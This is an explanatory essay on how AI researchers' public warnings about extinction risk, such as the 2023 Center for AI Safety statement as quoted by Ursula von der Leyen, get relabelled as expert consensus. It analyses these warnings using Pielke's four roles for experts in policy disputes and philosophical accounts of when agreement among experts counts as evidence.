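# How AI researchers' public statements on risk come to be read as expert consensus

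## Who speaks about AI risk, and in what forms

For several years, people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) have warned publicly that it could lead to human extinction. Most readers learn of these warnings from news reports, which often present them as what "experts" or "researchers" believe. An expert consensus, however, is agreement on a stated proposition among most of the people competent to judge it, reached in a way that makes the agreement evidence for the proposition. A warning from one person cannot meet this definition, and a warning signed by many people may not meet it either.

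The danger is usually called existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Academics dispute whether AI poses such a risk. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found a fragmented literature with bold claims that often lacked support. They are critics of the idea, and a more sympathetic reader might have judged the same papers less harshly. They also repeat an earlier review's observation that blogs, books and commentaries, which are not peer-reviewed, dominate the debate. Someone who wants to know what AI researchers think about extinction will mostly find posts, interviews, letters and speeches.

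### The speakers

The best-known speakers are executives of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Not all executives agree. About two weeks later, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, dismissed debates about human extinction as an "absurd use of our time and the public's mind space" (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’*).

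Lab researchers and other employees below the executive level also speak publicly about AI risk. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, according to a CNN wire story that Scripps News published as *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Employees who give figures like this usually speak for themselves, and the employer is named only to identify them. Readers can easily miss this because the employer's name is often what makes the remark news.

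Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest at how the largest AI companies handle the dangers of their work. Other people who have left labs take the opposite view. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in the same story that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Academics also disagree. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley signed the 2023 statement, while Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, told CNN that appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence were "handwaving".

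Some advocates have no research record in AI. Some of them belong to campaign groups such as ControlAI, which Fortune (2026) described in July as active in Germany, Canada and the United States. Others lend a famous name. Prince Harry and the political activist Steve Bannon signed an October 2025 petition for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far surpass human reasoning (Combs, 2025). Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most eminent researchers in the field, also signed it.

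Some people fit more than one description. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade is a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. He told the Los Angeles Times in *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) that the doomsday arguments "just don't really hold water". A reporter could truthfully call him an outside researcher or an OpenAI adviser, and the two descriptions would leave different impressions.

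### The forms

The shortest form is a personal probability, known informally as p(doom). Origo's *Áram nélkül, éhezve, káoszban* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives a common definition: the estimated probability that creating a highly advanced AI leads to human extinction or to humans losing control of the world. This definition covers two outcomes and sets no time limit, while Hubinger's figure covers only extinction within ten years. Someone using the broader definition could give a much higher number without disagreeing with him.

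A resignation statement is longer and mixes several kinds of claim. Coxon wrote on X that the companies were racing towards a superintelligence that improves itself, and that the people building AI really do think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many senior researchers sound more cautious in the press than they do in private, and urged researchers still at the labs to consider calling for different conditions. Fortune (2026) carried the complaint that the post was "broad ideas-based, not specific company wrongdoing". That description is fair, though a person can have good reason to resign over a general danger. Coxon's claims about his colleagues are harder to assess, because they are testimony about other people's private opinions and an outsider can't check them from the post. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a similar claim in 2023.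 Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* quotes him as saying that "doomers" were far more numerous, even inside the AI community, than people supposed, because many held such views privately.

The many people who sign an open letter usually did not draft it. In a survey, the researcher picks the people and words the question, and the respondents may not have wanted to say anything in public. The remaining form is the commissioned assessment, in which a government or other institution asks a group to review the evidence and report what it supports. The most often cited model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that reports on the state of climate science. An assessment tends to include conditions in its conclusion. The Los Angeles Times story includes an example of this style, from researchers at the policy institute RAND. They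 concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of safeguards in the command systems, and that this could change if AI entered the decision chain. Quoting the first point without the second misreports their conclusion.

### From a statement to "experts say"

The route from any of these forms to a general claim about experts has five steps.

1. Someone speaks, or signs.
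2. A reporter, an organiser or the speaker attaches a label, such as "researcher", "insider" or "godfather of AI".
3. A writer counts separate statements together.
4. Whoever writes the headline or the speech drops the qualifications.
5. Later speakers cite the summary instead of the original.

Public statements on risk can come to be read as expert consensus without anyone acting in bad faith. The CNN story of September 2026 opens with the claim that AI could exterminate humanity within the decade, "according to people in the artificial intelligence industry". Two of the people it quotes hold quite different views. Hubinger's figure was "greater than 10%", while Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, called extinction "the most likely outcome". The word "could" covers both views, so the opening is accurate but hides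 the size of the gap between them. The story does give Hubinger's number in the next paragraph, and its headline refers to "some researchers".

The same wire story can run under different headlines. Another wire story of that month appeared as ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), with a headline that continued "that researchers say could put humanity at risk". WGAU's *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) carries that headline and a second one, which ends "and their skeptics". People who see only the first headline learn what researchers say, but not that others disagree.

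Probability estimates lose their attribution in much the same way. In October 2025, the Fox News column *Apocalypse Now?* quoted a University of Chicago professor who wrote that "some industry leaders" put the probability of an AI cataclysm at 25%, and that the data behind such estimates "remains mysterious". In the next sentence, the columnist wrote that there is "a 1 in 4 chance" of AI wiping out humanity. He was partly joking, but the joke depends on readers finding it natural to treat some leaders' estimate as the actual probability.

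Labels can also exaggerate the authority of skeptics. In *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction*, a press release from the Australian university RMIT, the "AI experts" who play down the danger include a professor of cybersecurity and a research associate in media and communication. Both may have useful things to say about AI, but the label does not show that they are better placed to judge the risk of extinction than the people they disagree with.

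### A case: von der Leyen's speech of September 2023

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement went through all five steps in less than four months, and its text is short enough to follow word by word. It holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no probability, date or policy. The Center's page for it, *Statement on AI Risk*, lists opening up discussion as one aim. The other is to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who take the most severe risks seriously, so the organisers meant from the start for people to count the names.

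On 30 May 2023, the day the statement was published, reporters described its more than 350 signers in different ways. DW's headline, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), attributed the warning to executives. The Business Standard's headline, *Experts raise 'risk of extinction' from AI*, attributed it to experts, although the article's first sentence begins with executives. Goudarzi (2023) wrote of "industry professionals" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Next Web, in *AI poses 'risk of extinction,' warn European tech luminaries* (2023), noted with some surprise that the musician Grimes had signed.

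Within weeks of the statement's release, The Week's explainer *AI* (June 2023) put three things in one paragraph on what AI experts are afraid of: the statement itself, which it attributed to "more than 350 AI researchers and engineers"; the median answer from a 2022 survey, a 1 in 10 chance of extinction or severe disempowerment; and a remark by Hinton, with his nickname "godfather of AI". Together they read as a single body of opinion, although a signature, a survey median and an interview measure different things. The attribution also counted the executives and public figures who signed as researchers and engineers.

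On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, gave her annual State of the Union speech to the European Parliament. She listed what AI will improve, then turned to "the very real threats" (von der Leyen, 2023). She told the members that hundreds of "leading AI developers, academics and experts" had recently issued a one-sentence warning, and she read it out.

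Von der Leyen's quotation matches the original word for word, but her credit is slightly off. The Center credits "AI experts and public figures", and she left out the public figures. The Center lists each signer under "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures", and the notable figures make up more than a third of the first fifty names on its page. They include Altman, Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu and the climate writer Bill McKibben, as well as professors of law and of climate science. These professors are academics, but a listener would hardly picture them on hearing "leading AI developers, academics and experts".

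She also used the sentence to support points that are not in its text. She cited it as proof of "very real threats" before proposing a global framework and a body like the IPCC to assess AI's risks and benefits. Calling the threats real is reasonable, since anyone who calls for mitigating a risk presupposes that it exists. She presented the proposals as her own, with "I believe", but a listener could still come away thinking that hundreds of AI experts had endorsed them, when the signers had agreed only on a priority. Compared with other uses of the statement, hers was fairly careful.

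Attribution of the warning became looser afterwards. Two days later the Italian news agency ANSA (2023) repeated it with von der Leyen's description of the signers, "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts", in place of the list itself. *The robots are coming…*, a column by the computer scientist Felienne Hermans, published as Felienne, reported that the Commission's press statements and posts on X had used the first half of the sentence without mentioning any signers. In that version it reads as the Commission's own finding. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) wrote in October that von der Leyen had "directly quoted the Center for AI Safety", which is the right source, although she had not named the Center in the speech. In April 2026, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) described the text she repeated as a letter published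 "by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic". Both men did sign it, but the Center published it, and Hinton's and Bengio's names come first on the list. Von der Leyen and Kayser-Bril each credited the part of the list that suited their argument. She was arguing that the EU should act on an expert warning, and Kayser-Bril that talk of extinction serves the industry.

Two later speeches by von der Leyen show the fourth step more plainly. They concern AI's abilities rather than its dangers, but the mechanism is the same. In the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, given in Paris in February 2025, she said, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." In her budget speech that May, as reproduced by EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber, "some" became "we": "Now we expect this to happen already next year." The Irish Council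 for Civil Liberties filed a freedom of information request to learn the basis for the claim. Combs reported that the Commission's sources were statements by three chief executives: Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

More than 70 scientists then asked her to withdraw the remark, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the speech. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, later put the number of signers at more than 200 "scientists and scholars". This is again a list of names under a label, and it should be read with the same care as the 2023 list.

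### Three questions to ask of a statement

Labels and headlines are a poor guide to a statement's worth, so readers have to check the statement itself and ask three questions about it.

Someone who speaks about AI risk may be describing a danger, advocating a response, or both. Coxon described what he believed the danger to be and also urged his former peers to act. A reader may accept his description without accepting his call to action, or the reverse.

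A count of how many competent people agree should include only those who agree with the particular claim. More than 350 people agreed in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but their signatures don't show how many would have accepted Hubinger's figure of 10%.

A job at a frontier lab can give a speaker knowledge that outsiders lack and also an interest in how the public sees the company.

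## The four roles an expert can take in a policy dispute

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke, a political scientist who has written mostly about climate and disasters, describes four roles that scientists and other experts can take in politics. Readers can use these roles to separate description from advocacy in a statement like Coxon's. The roles are ideal types, and one person can move between them. In *Five Modes of Science Engagement* (2015), Pielke gives himself as an example, since he argued for a carbon tax while also helping an expert committee whose job was to answer questions and lay out options.

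### The two axes

Pielke derives the roles from two things experts disagree about. One is the place of science in society. In what he calls the linear model, knowledge comes before action and should sometimes compel a particular policy. In the stakeholder model, science that bears on policy is never free of values, and its users' needs should help shape what scientists study.

The other is democracy, of which Pielke describes two views. The first, which he names after James Madison, the fourth US president, treats politics as a contest between interest groups, in which scientists use their knowledge to support a cause as anyone else might. The second, which he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, holds that experts serve democracy by clarifying which options the people in charge have.

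| Role | View of science | View of democracy | Help for a visitor who wants dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Linear | Madison | Explains what a healthy diet contains |
| Science arbiter | Linear | Schattschneider | Answers the visitor's questions, like a hotel concierge |
| Issue advocate | Stakeholder | Madison | Steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant |
| Honest broker | Stakeholder | Schattschneider | Gives information on all the restaurants |

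The dinner illustration is Pielke's own. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology, retells it in *Speaking Honestly to Power* (2008), her critical review of his book for *American Scientist*.

The names "advocate" and "honest broker" can mislead. Pielke defines an advocate as an expert who wants to narrow the available choices, often to a single one, and he regards the role as a noble calling that most experts fall into by default. "Honest" refers to the broker's commitment to show the whole range of options, as a travel website lists flights without recommending a destination. It has little to do with telling the truth, so an advocate can be more accurate than a broker.

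Pielke also denies that there is a fifth role, the "science communicator" who only wants to improve public debate. This matters for the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, because one of its stated aims was to open up discussion. Pielke counts arguing for a "direction of travel" as advocacy, and a call to make reducing the risk of extinction a global priority seems to qualify. The advocacy is limited, because the statement rules out only neglecting the risk, but the signers did more than report a finding.

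### Tornadoes and abortion

For Pielke, which role fits depends on whether the people who must decide share the relevant values and whether uncertainty is low. In his thought experiment, fifty people are in an auditorium when someone shouts that a tornado is coming, and they must decide whether to go down to the basement. They all want to live, so facts about the tornado's location and speed will more or less settle what they do. If the same fifty people had to decide whether their community should permit abortion, no amount of new information would bring the two sides together.

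In "tornado politics" an expert can safely stick to the facts. She acts as a pure scientist if she has no link to the decision, or as a science arbiter if someone asks her questions. In "abortion politics" facts alone cannot settle the matter, and an expert who takes part acts either as an advocate, who argues for one outcome, or as a broker, who sets out several.

A dispute has to meet both conditions to count as tornado politics. People with identical values can still be unable to decide what to do if they cannot tell what will happen, and good evidence may not reduce disagreement between people with different values. In *The Honest Broker* Pielke defines uncertainty as a situation in which more than one outcome is consistent with our expectations. He warns that research meant to reduce uncertainty often increases it, and that even when uncertainty does fall, political agreement may not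 follow.

### Stealth advocacy

Pielke most harshly criticizes experts who argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science, which he calls stealth advocacy. In a Free Mind Podcast interview (*Roger Pielke Jr. Podcast Transcript*), he said that the phrase "just follow the science" embodies it. His example was the claim that, according to the IPCC, the world has to cut emissions by 50% by 2030. Cuts of that size are necessary only if we want a certain probability of keeping warming to 1.5 degrees, a target governments chose through political negotiation. People who leave out that condition make it seem as if scientists had found that we must act.

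The interviewer then proposed an honest version, in which a scientist says that the world will probably miss the target without such cuts, explains why this worries her personally, and says she therefore wants to stop using oil. Pielke said that was perfectly fine, since he objected only to hiding the advocacy.

An expert can also advocate without realizing it. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025) interviewed climate scientists about their public role and describe in *Advocacy* how this happens. A scientist presents her research to policymakers and carefully avoids recommending anything, though she thinks policy obviously needs to change. When nothing changes, she concludes that they did not understand and explains it again. But they may have understood and weighed the matter differently, in which case she is pressing her own values on them while believing she is teaching them science.

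In 2015 Pielke went further and wrote that the expert's intent "really doesn't matter". He argued that once an issue is politicised, one side or another will seize on any statement an expert makes without political context, which results in stealth advocacy. He is right that experts should expect this, but calling it stealth advocacy stretches the term to cover people who made no argument, and blames them for what others do with their words. For example, the signers of the 2023 statement did not become stealth advocates for von der Leyen's global framework for AI when she quoted the statement just before proposing it.

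### Where AI risk falls

AI risk can arguably be treated as tornado politics. Almost nobody wants humanity to die out, so people's values look as uniform as they were in the auditorium, and the remaining question is how likely extinction is.

People agree on the outcome to avoid but disagree about what they would give up to avoid it. Sheltering from a tornado in a basement requires almost no sacrifice. Stopping or slowing AI would mean giving up some benefits, possibly including medical ones, and the people who lose them may not be the people the delay protects. People's values also shape how much weight they give future generations and how large a risk they think anyone may impose on people who never agreed to it, so two people who agree that the chance of disaster is 10% can still disagree about whether to halt AI development.

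Uncertainty is high as well. People who work on AI or computer security range from Soares, who expects extinction, to Guerrero-Saade, who dismisses the doomsday arguments. Someone in the auditorium could settle the question by looking out of the window, but no agreed observation would settle this one.

By Pielke's test, the overall dispute is a case of abortion politics, and an expert who joins it will be acting as an advocate or a broker even if she thinks of herself as neither. Narrower questions can still be tornado politics. For example, a science arbiter can answer whether a given model can break into a given computer network under test conditions, but not whether the company should release the model anyway.

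### One sentence in four roles

Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab says, "There is at least a 10% chance of catastrophe." The conclusions a listener may draw from this statement depend on which role she is speaking in.

She might give the 10% figure in a seminar, as a pure scientist, with no decision in view. A listener may infer that she has thought about the evidence and arrived at this figure. The figure is either her own judgement or the output of a model that depends on someone's judgement. It sounds like a measurement, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. It is good evidence of what she believes, but it is evidence about the world only to the extent that people like her have skill at this kind of forecast. The listener learns nothing about what her colleagues think.

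Now suppose a parliamentary committee asks her how likely AI is to cause more than a million deaths by 2040 if current policies continue. Unlike her earlier sentence, this question specifies a period, a meaning for "catastrophe" and an assumption about policy. The members can take her reply as an answer to that question only. They can also expect more of her than the seminar did, because a science arbiter reports on the state of knowledge as well as her own opinion. If half of her field would say 1%, she ought to tell them. They cannot infer that she considers 10% too high, because that depends on what they would sacrifice to lower it, and they did not ask her about that.

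At a rally she adds, "So we should stop training larger models." A listener may infer that she thinks a 10% risk justifies stopping. He should also assume that she chose the figure, and the words "at least", because they help her case. Someone can say "at least 10%" whether their best guess is 12% or 70%. Her estimate could still be right, and a listener who dislikes her policy needs a separate reason to reject it. Even if he accepts the estimate, she hasn't yet given him a reason to prefer a halt to some milder measure.

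As an honest broker, she would put the figure in a briefing alongside other people's estimates and say how each available policy might change it. The policies could include carrying on as now, compulsory testing before release, and an international halt. The 10% would apply to only one of these, probably carrying on as now. A reader of the briefing may infer that she thinks the options are real and the choice is his, but not that she has no preference. The role is very hard to fill in this case because a full briefing needs an estimate for every option, and a researcher who can barely defend one figure is unlikely to be able to defend three. She may have to leave most of the estimates blank and say so.

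In the stealth version, she would say, "The science shows at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, so we have to stop." She would be presenting her personal estimate as a scientific finding and leaving unstated her judgement that the risk is intolerable. She could make the same case openly by saying that she puts the chance at 10% or more, thinks this is far too much to risk for faster progress, and would therefore stop.

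Most people will read a researcher's statement in a news report that doesn't mention whether she made it at a seminar, in answer to a committee's question or at a rally. They then have to infer her role from what the report does include, and it is safest to assume only that a named person holds this opinion.

### Objections to the typology

Some philosophers would deny that the pure scientist is possible. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, we should want far better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of some ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

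Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied that a scientist need not accept hypotheses. She can report a probability, as AI researchers appear to do when they give a p(doom) figure, and let other people decide what to do about it. Rudner had already anticipated this reply and argued that saying a hypothesis has a certain probability also means accepting a claim, on evidence that someone has judged sufficient. His answer has some force for AI. A researcher who fears false reassurance more than false alarm will be readier to publish a 10% estimate on thin evidence, while one with the opposite fear may look at the same papers and say there is no scientific basis for any number. Their disagreement can look purely factual when it is partly about which mistake would be worse.

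Heather Douglas, who did much to revive this argument, allows values to affect how much evidence a scientist demands but not to replace evidence. The introductory material to her lectures, *The Rightful Place of Science*, adds that using science is always a choice based on values. Her distinction preserves part of the pure scientist's role. A researcher has to set a threshold for evidence, but she can say where she set it and why, and she can refuse to let her policy preferences change her estimate.

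Pielke himself says the role does not really exist, because whoever funds research expects it to be useful. He jokes in the interview that filling it would take a billion dollars from Elon Musk and a desert island with no internet. This is a weaker reason than Rudner's, because a scientist on that island would be free of funders but would still have to decide how much evidence was enough.

Jasanoff objects to the line between tornado and abortion politics, which she says keeps moving as knowledge grows. For instance, people once regarded high-carbon habits as a matter of lifestyle, but climate science has changed how they judge those habits. If she is right, placing AI risk on the abortion side is provisional. A well-documented near-disaster, or a plainly effective method of controlling AI systems, could move parts of the dispute to the tornado side.

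She also denies that experts always serve the public best by widening the options. In 1984 the Warnock Commission in Britain proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research, which is thought to have served both scientists and the public by easing some of the conflict over values. This is a good counterexample, but it took a commission to negotiate the limit, so the case gives little support to a single researcher who announces one.

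*Of Issue Advocates and Honest Brokers* (Bienzeisler, 2025) lists *Review of Roger S. Pielke, Jr., The Honest Broker* (Brown, 2008) among the works that contest the typology. Bienzeisler also doubts that science arbiters would wait for questions in an emergency like the COVID-19 pandemic. People who believe that AI is an emergency could raise the same doubt.

Pielke and his critics also doubt that one person can be an honest broker. Experts usually disagree about what the science shows, everyone has biases, and hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a policy. Pielke concludes that committees do the job best, as assessment panels try to. But committees can fail at it too, and Pielke accuses the IPCC itself of stealth advocacy, according to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology.

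An individual expert could aim for a more modest standard. Jasanoff would have experts act as brokers of *scientific* alternatives who disclose the limits of what they know. For the 10% claim, one person could do this by saying which assumptions lead to 1% and which to 50%. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* recommends another standard, the political scientist Charles Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan". This expert admits that her work serves some interests and values over others, yet tries to help solve the shared problem without trying to close off choices. Both standards seem more realistic for someone on a lab's payroll than full honest brokering.

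### How scientists see their own roles

Some scientists think they have a duty to advocate. Messling and colleagues conducted 47 interviews in the United States and Britain between April and August 2018, 41 of them with natural scientists and six with people who mainly communicate climate science. One interviewee compared scientists who keep silent to a doctor who doesn't tell a patient about a cancer. Others pointed out that the public had paid for their research. Another said people had accused him of siding with opponents of climate policy simply because he kept quiet.

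Their colleagues worried that advocacy biases research, or makes it look biased, and that it abuses a scientist's authority. The worry about authority applied mainly to experts who speak outside their field, since a lay audience can't tell where the field ends. It also applied to scientists who speak as private citizens. Interviewees said that audiences still treated these scientists as authorities even after they had made clear that they were not speaking as experts. An AI researcher who speaks in a personal capacity can expect the same. Some interviewees would go no further than informing the public. They would give a talk about the danger and leave the decision to voters.

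The doctor comparison supports a duty to warn better than it supports a duty to campaign. A doctor who says "you may have cancer" is reporting a diagnosis, and she can add "stop smoking" without controversy because her patient wants to live and the advice is well tested. The AI researcher's warning may be as urgent, but her remedy is untested and her audience disagrees about what they should give up for it. The argument from public funding doesn't apply to employees of private labs, but the argument from special knowledge does, and it may be stronger for them because they see systems that outsiders cannot.

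Pielke's scheme allows for such a duty, since he does not object to open advocacy. Surveys and experiments that Messling and colleagues review suggest that advocacy does not generally damage climate scientists' credibility with the public. The interviewees worried more about what their peers would think, and younger ones talked of waiting until they had made their reputations.

The interviews show what reasons scientists give but not how common each one is. Bienzeisler provides some numbers from a survey, conducted in December 2022 and January 2023, of 205 American and 174 German scientists who had published on COVID-19 in medical journals. The scientists rated nine statements about how they contribute to public debates, such as "I fight for my political convictions", on a scale from 1 to 7. Bienzeisler then used a statistical method to sort them by their pattern of answers, and settled on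 four groups.

The largest group (45%), which he calls Moderate Mainstreamers, gave middling answers on political involvement and neutrality. Issue Advisors (29%) kept out of politics, scoring 2.4 out of 7, but were confident that their expertise should guide policy (5.6). Issue Advocates (14%) scored high on both (5.9 and 6.3). Honest Brokers, the remaining 12%, stayed out of politics and claimed little authority over policy (3.2).

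Issue Advisors are especially interesting to anyone reading expert statements because they see themselves as neutral but also believe that their knowledge justifies particular steps. Pielke has no separate category for this combination. The label "Honest Brokers" fits imperfectly because none of the nine statements covered whether a scientist lays out several policy options. The group therefore consists of people who hold back, which is only part of what Pielke meant.

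Bienzeisler also ran an experiment to look for stealth advocacy. Each scientist read about a study suggesting that COVID-19 had become endemic, a study suggesting that it had not, or a neutral description. They then said how important it was to communicate the policy relevance of the results. If scientists were choosing their advice to suit their politics, opponents of containment measures should have been keener to publicise the endemic result, and supporters less keen. He found no such pattern in either country.

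The data are too weak to support his conclusion that he has dispelled the accusation against pandemic scientists. Only 6% of the Americans and 9% of the Germans he approached took part, and they said what they would advise colleagues to do in a hypothetical case. The experiment also tested for only one kind of stealth advocacy, selective emphasis, and could not detect the sincere kind, in which a scientist believes that the facts dictate the policy. Other answers suggest that the sincere kind may be common. Only 10% of the Americans and 12% of the Germans scored below the midpoint on a scale of agreement that science should direct policy, which included items such as "Science should clearly tell policymakers how to address these problems."

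Pandemic and climate scientists work in older fields than AI safety, and mostly for universities and research institutes. Their answers are a reason to expect that AI researchers' roles are also mixed and only partly thought through, but the percentages can't be assumed to apply to AI researchers.

### Advocates and brokers in US rulemaking

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) applies Pielke's roles directly to AI policy. When a US federal agency plans a new rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite written comments from anyone, and consider them. To find out who supplies regulators with evidence, and what kind, the researchers collected the comments on 40 AI dockets, which are the public files on proposed rules or requests for information. Critics of the industry fear "information capture", in which companies gain control of a rule by overwhelming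 the regulator with technical material.

Nearly 13,700 comments came in. The team removed duplicates from mass campaigns, some other files, and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. The remaining 2,664 comments represent organised commenters much better than the public. A language model then extracted the citations. In a check against hand-labelled documents, about four in five of the citation items it extracted were correct.

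Businesses cited less than every other kind of organisation. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations, while a university comment of the same length contained nearly ten, or 2.4 times as many. The table compares each kind of organisation's citations with those of businesses at equal length, and the last column shows the share of cited works that came from the commenter's own organisation.

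| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources | Own work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 15.6% |
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 | 40.3% |
| Civil society | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 13.7% |
| Government | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 15.6% |
| Trade association | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.6% |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | not given |

A few of these ratios are too imprecise to distinguish from 1, including the legal figures for universities and government. The main text gives 7.84 for universities' research articles while the chart gives 8.16, but the difference is too small to matter. The sources businesses cited were mostly websites. Tran and colleagues therefore find little sign that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with literature, though they note that companies have other ways to influence policy, such as lobbying and testifying to Congress.

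Commenters of all types cited their own work. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% did so at least once, but just 38 organisations produced 54.8% of all the self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. The team had expected businesses to stand out, but found no reliable difference between the types in whether they cited their own work. The team writes in its discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often, but by its own figures universities do so at more than twice the rate. Preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, were common everywhere and made up 41.9% of all research citations, but businesses relied on them more when citing themselves, at 64.1% of self-citations against 38.5% for universities.

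Tran and colleagues classify civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cited every type of source more than businesses did. They place universities and government bodies, which cited mainly the kind of material they produce themselves, closer to science arbiters. They classify businesses as issue advocates because businesses cited little and relied on their own standing and experience.

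The counts are useful, but they do not establish which role a commenter took. Pielke distinguishes advocates from brokers by whether they narrow or widen the choice of policies, and the study did not record which policies each comment favoured. A comment can cite many sources and still argue for a single policy, as a legal brief does for a verdict. The paper acknowledges the limitation and calls its measures indicators of a comment's capacity to broaden or narrow the evidence, but then claims "clear evidence" that businesses are advocates. It also describes civil society groups as "drawing on whatever sources support their position", which fits an advocate well.

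A comment with few citations is just as ambiguous. A company that explains how its own system works may have nothing published to cite, and could be answering the agency's question as a science arbiter would. The category of websites also includes companies' technical reports, so some of what the study counts as informal may be substantial research. The team also did not examine how commenters used their citations, or whether regulators took notice of them.

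The paper also suggests, more cautiously, that roles may belong to particular organisations and not to whole sectors, since self-citation varied more between organisations than between types. To find out which commenters are brokers, someone would have to read the comments and record how many policies each one treats as open. Until then, a nonprofit or university that comments on an AI rule has no better claim to be called an honest broker than a company does.

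## When agreement among experts is evidence

People tend to trust a claim more when many experts agree with it, whatever role each expert has taken. How much more they should trust it depends on exactly what the experts agree on and how they came to agree.

### Four kinds of agreement

People call it consensus when experts agree on a fact, a probability, or a policy, or agree only that a subject deserves attention.

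When experts agree on a fact, they agree about something that is already true or false, such as whether human activity is warming the climate. AI specialists can likewise agree that a particular model broke into a particular network during a test.

Agreement on a probability is harder to recognise, because a group's average can be a figure that none of its members believes. Suppose five researchers put the chance of extinction from AI at zero and five others put it at 20%. Their average is 10%, but anyone who reported that "researchers estimate 10%" would imply an agreement that doesn't exist. Researchers agree on a probability only if their individual estimates are close together and refer to the same event over the same period.

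Experts can support the same policy while disagreeing about how likely a risk is. Someone who expects extinction and someone who worries only about fraud can both support mandatory testing of AI models before release, so expert support for testing is weak evidence of how likely extinction is.

Experts can most easily agree that a subject deserves attention, because someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% can both accept that. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement mostly expresses this kind of agreement, although calling the risk a "global priority" also ranks it against other problems.

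### When agreement indicates knowledge

The Roman physician Galen thought that philosophers' disagreement showed that they lacked knowledge, while John Stuart Mill argued that we need dissent to correct our mistakes. Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, asks when an outsider who cannot check a claim may infer from researchers' agreement that it is true. Researchers may agree because they have found something out, but also because they share a bias or face a common opponent. Miller argues that the inference is sound when knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement, which means ruling out luck, shared error and motives unrelated to the truth.

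The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued, in work that Miller discusses, that a second person's agreement adds weight to a claim only if she would be more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. Followers who repeat whatever their guru tells them would agree in either case, so a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own word. Goldman therefore wanted people to reach their beliefs at least partly independently. Miller objects that scientists who criticise and rely on one another's work become less independent, yet often reach better conclusions than they would alone.

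Another philosopher, Aviezer Tucker, thinks agreement within a group points to knowledge if the group is large, nobody has coerced it, and its members share no interest, ideology or bias that would explain the agreement. Soviet biologists' support for Trofim Lysenko's theory of how organisms adapt fails this test because dissenters risked being sent to the Gulag.

Miriam Solomon, a philosopher of science, doubts that even these conditions are enough. In *Social Empiricism* (2001) she argues that scientists choose theories partly for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as pride or a taste for simplicity, and that different reasons can happen to lead different people to the same view. Miller supports her argument with the history of stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, scientists wrongly agreed that excess acid caused ulcers, though no single bias united them. An influential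 paper seemed to have refuted the rival theory that bacteria were responsible, and accepted physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach. Drug companies also had little reason to promote a theory on which a single course of antibiotics would replace years of antacids. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and then cured himself. He later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

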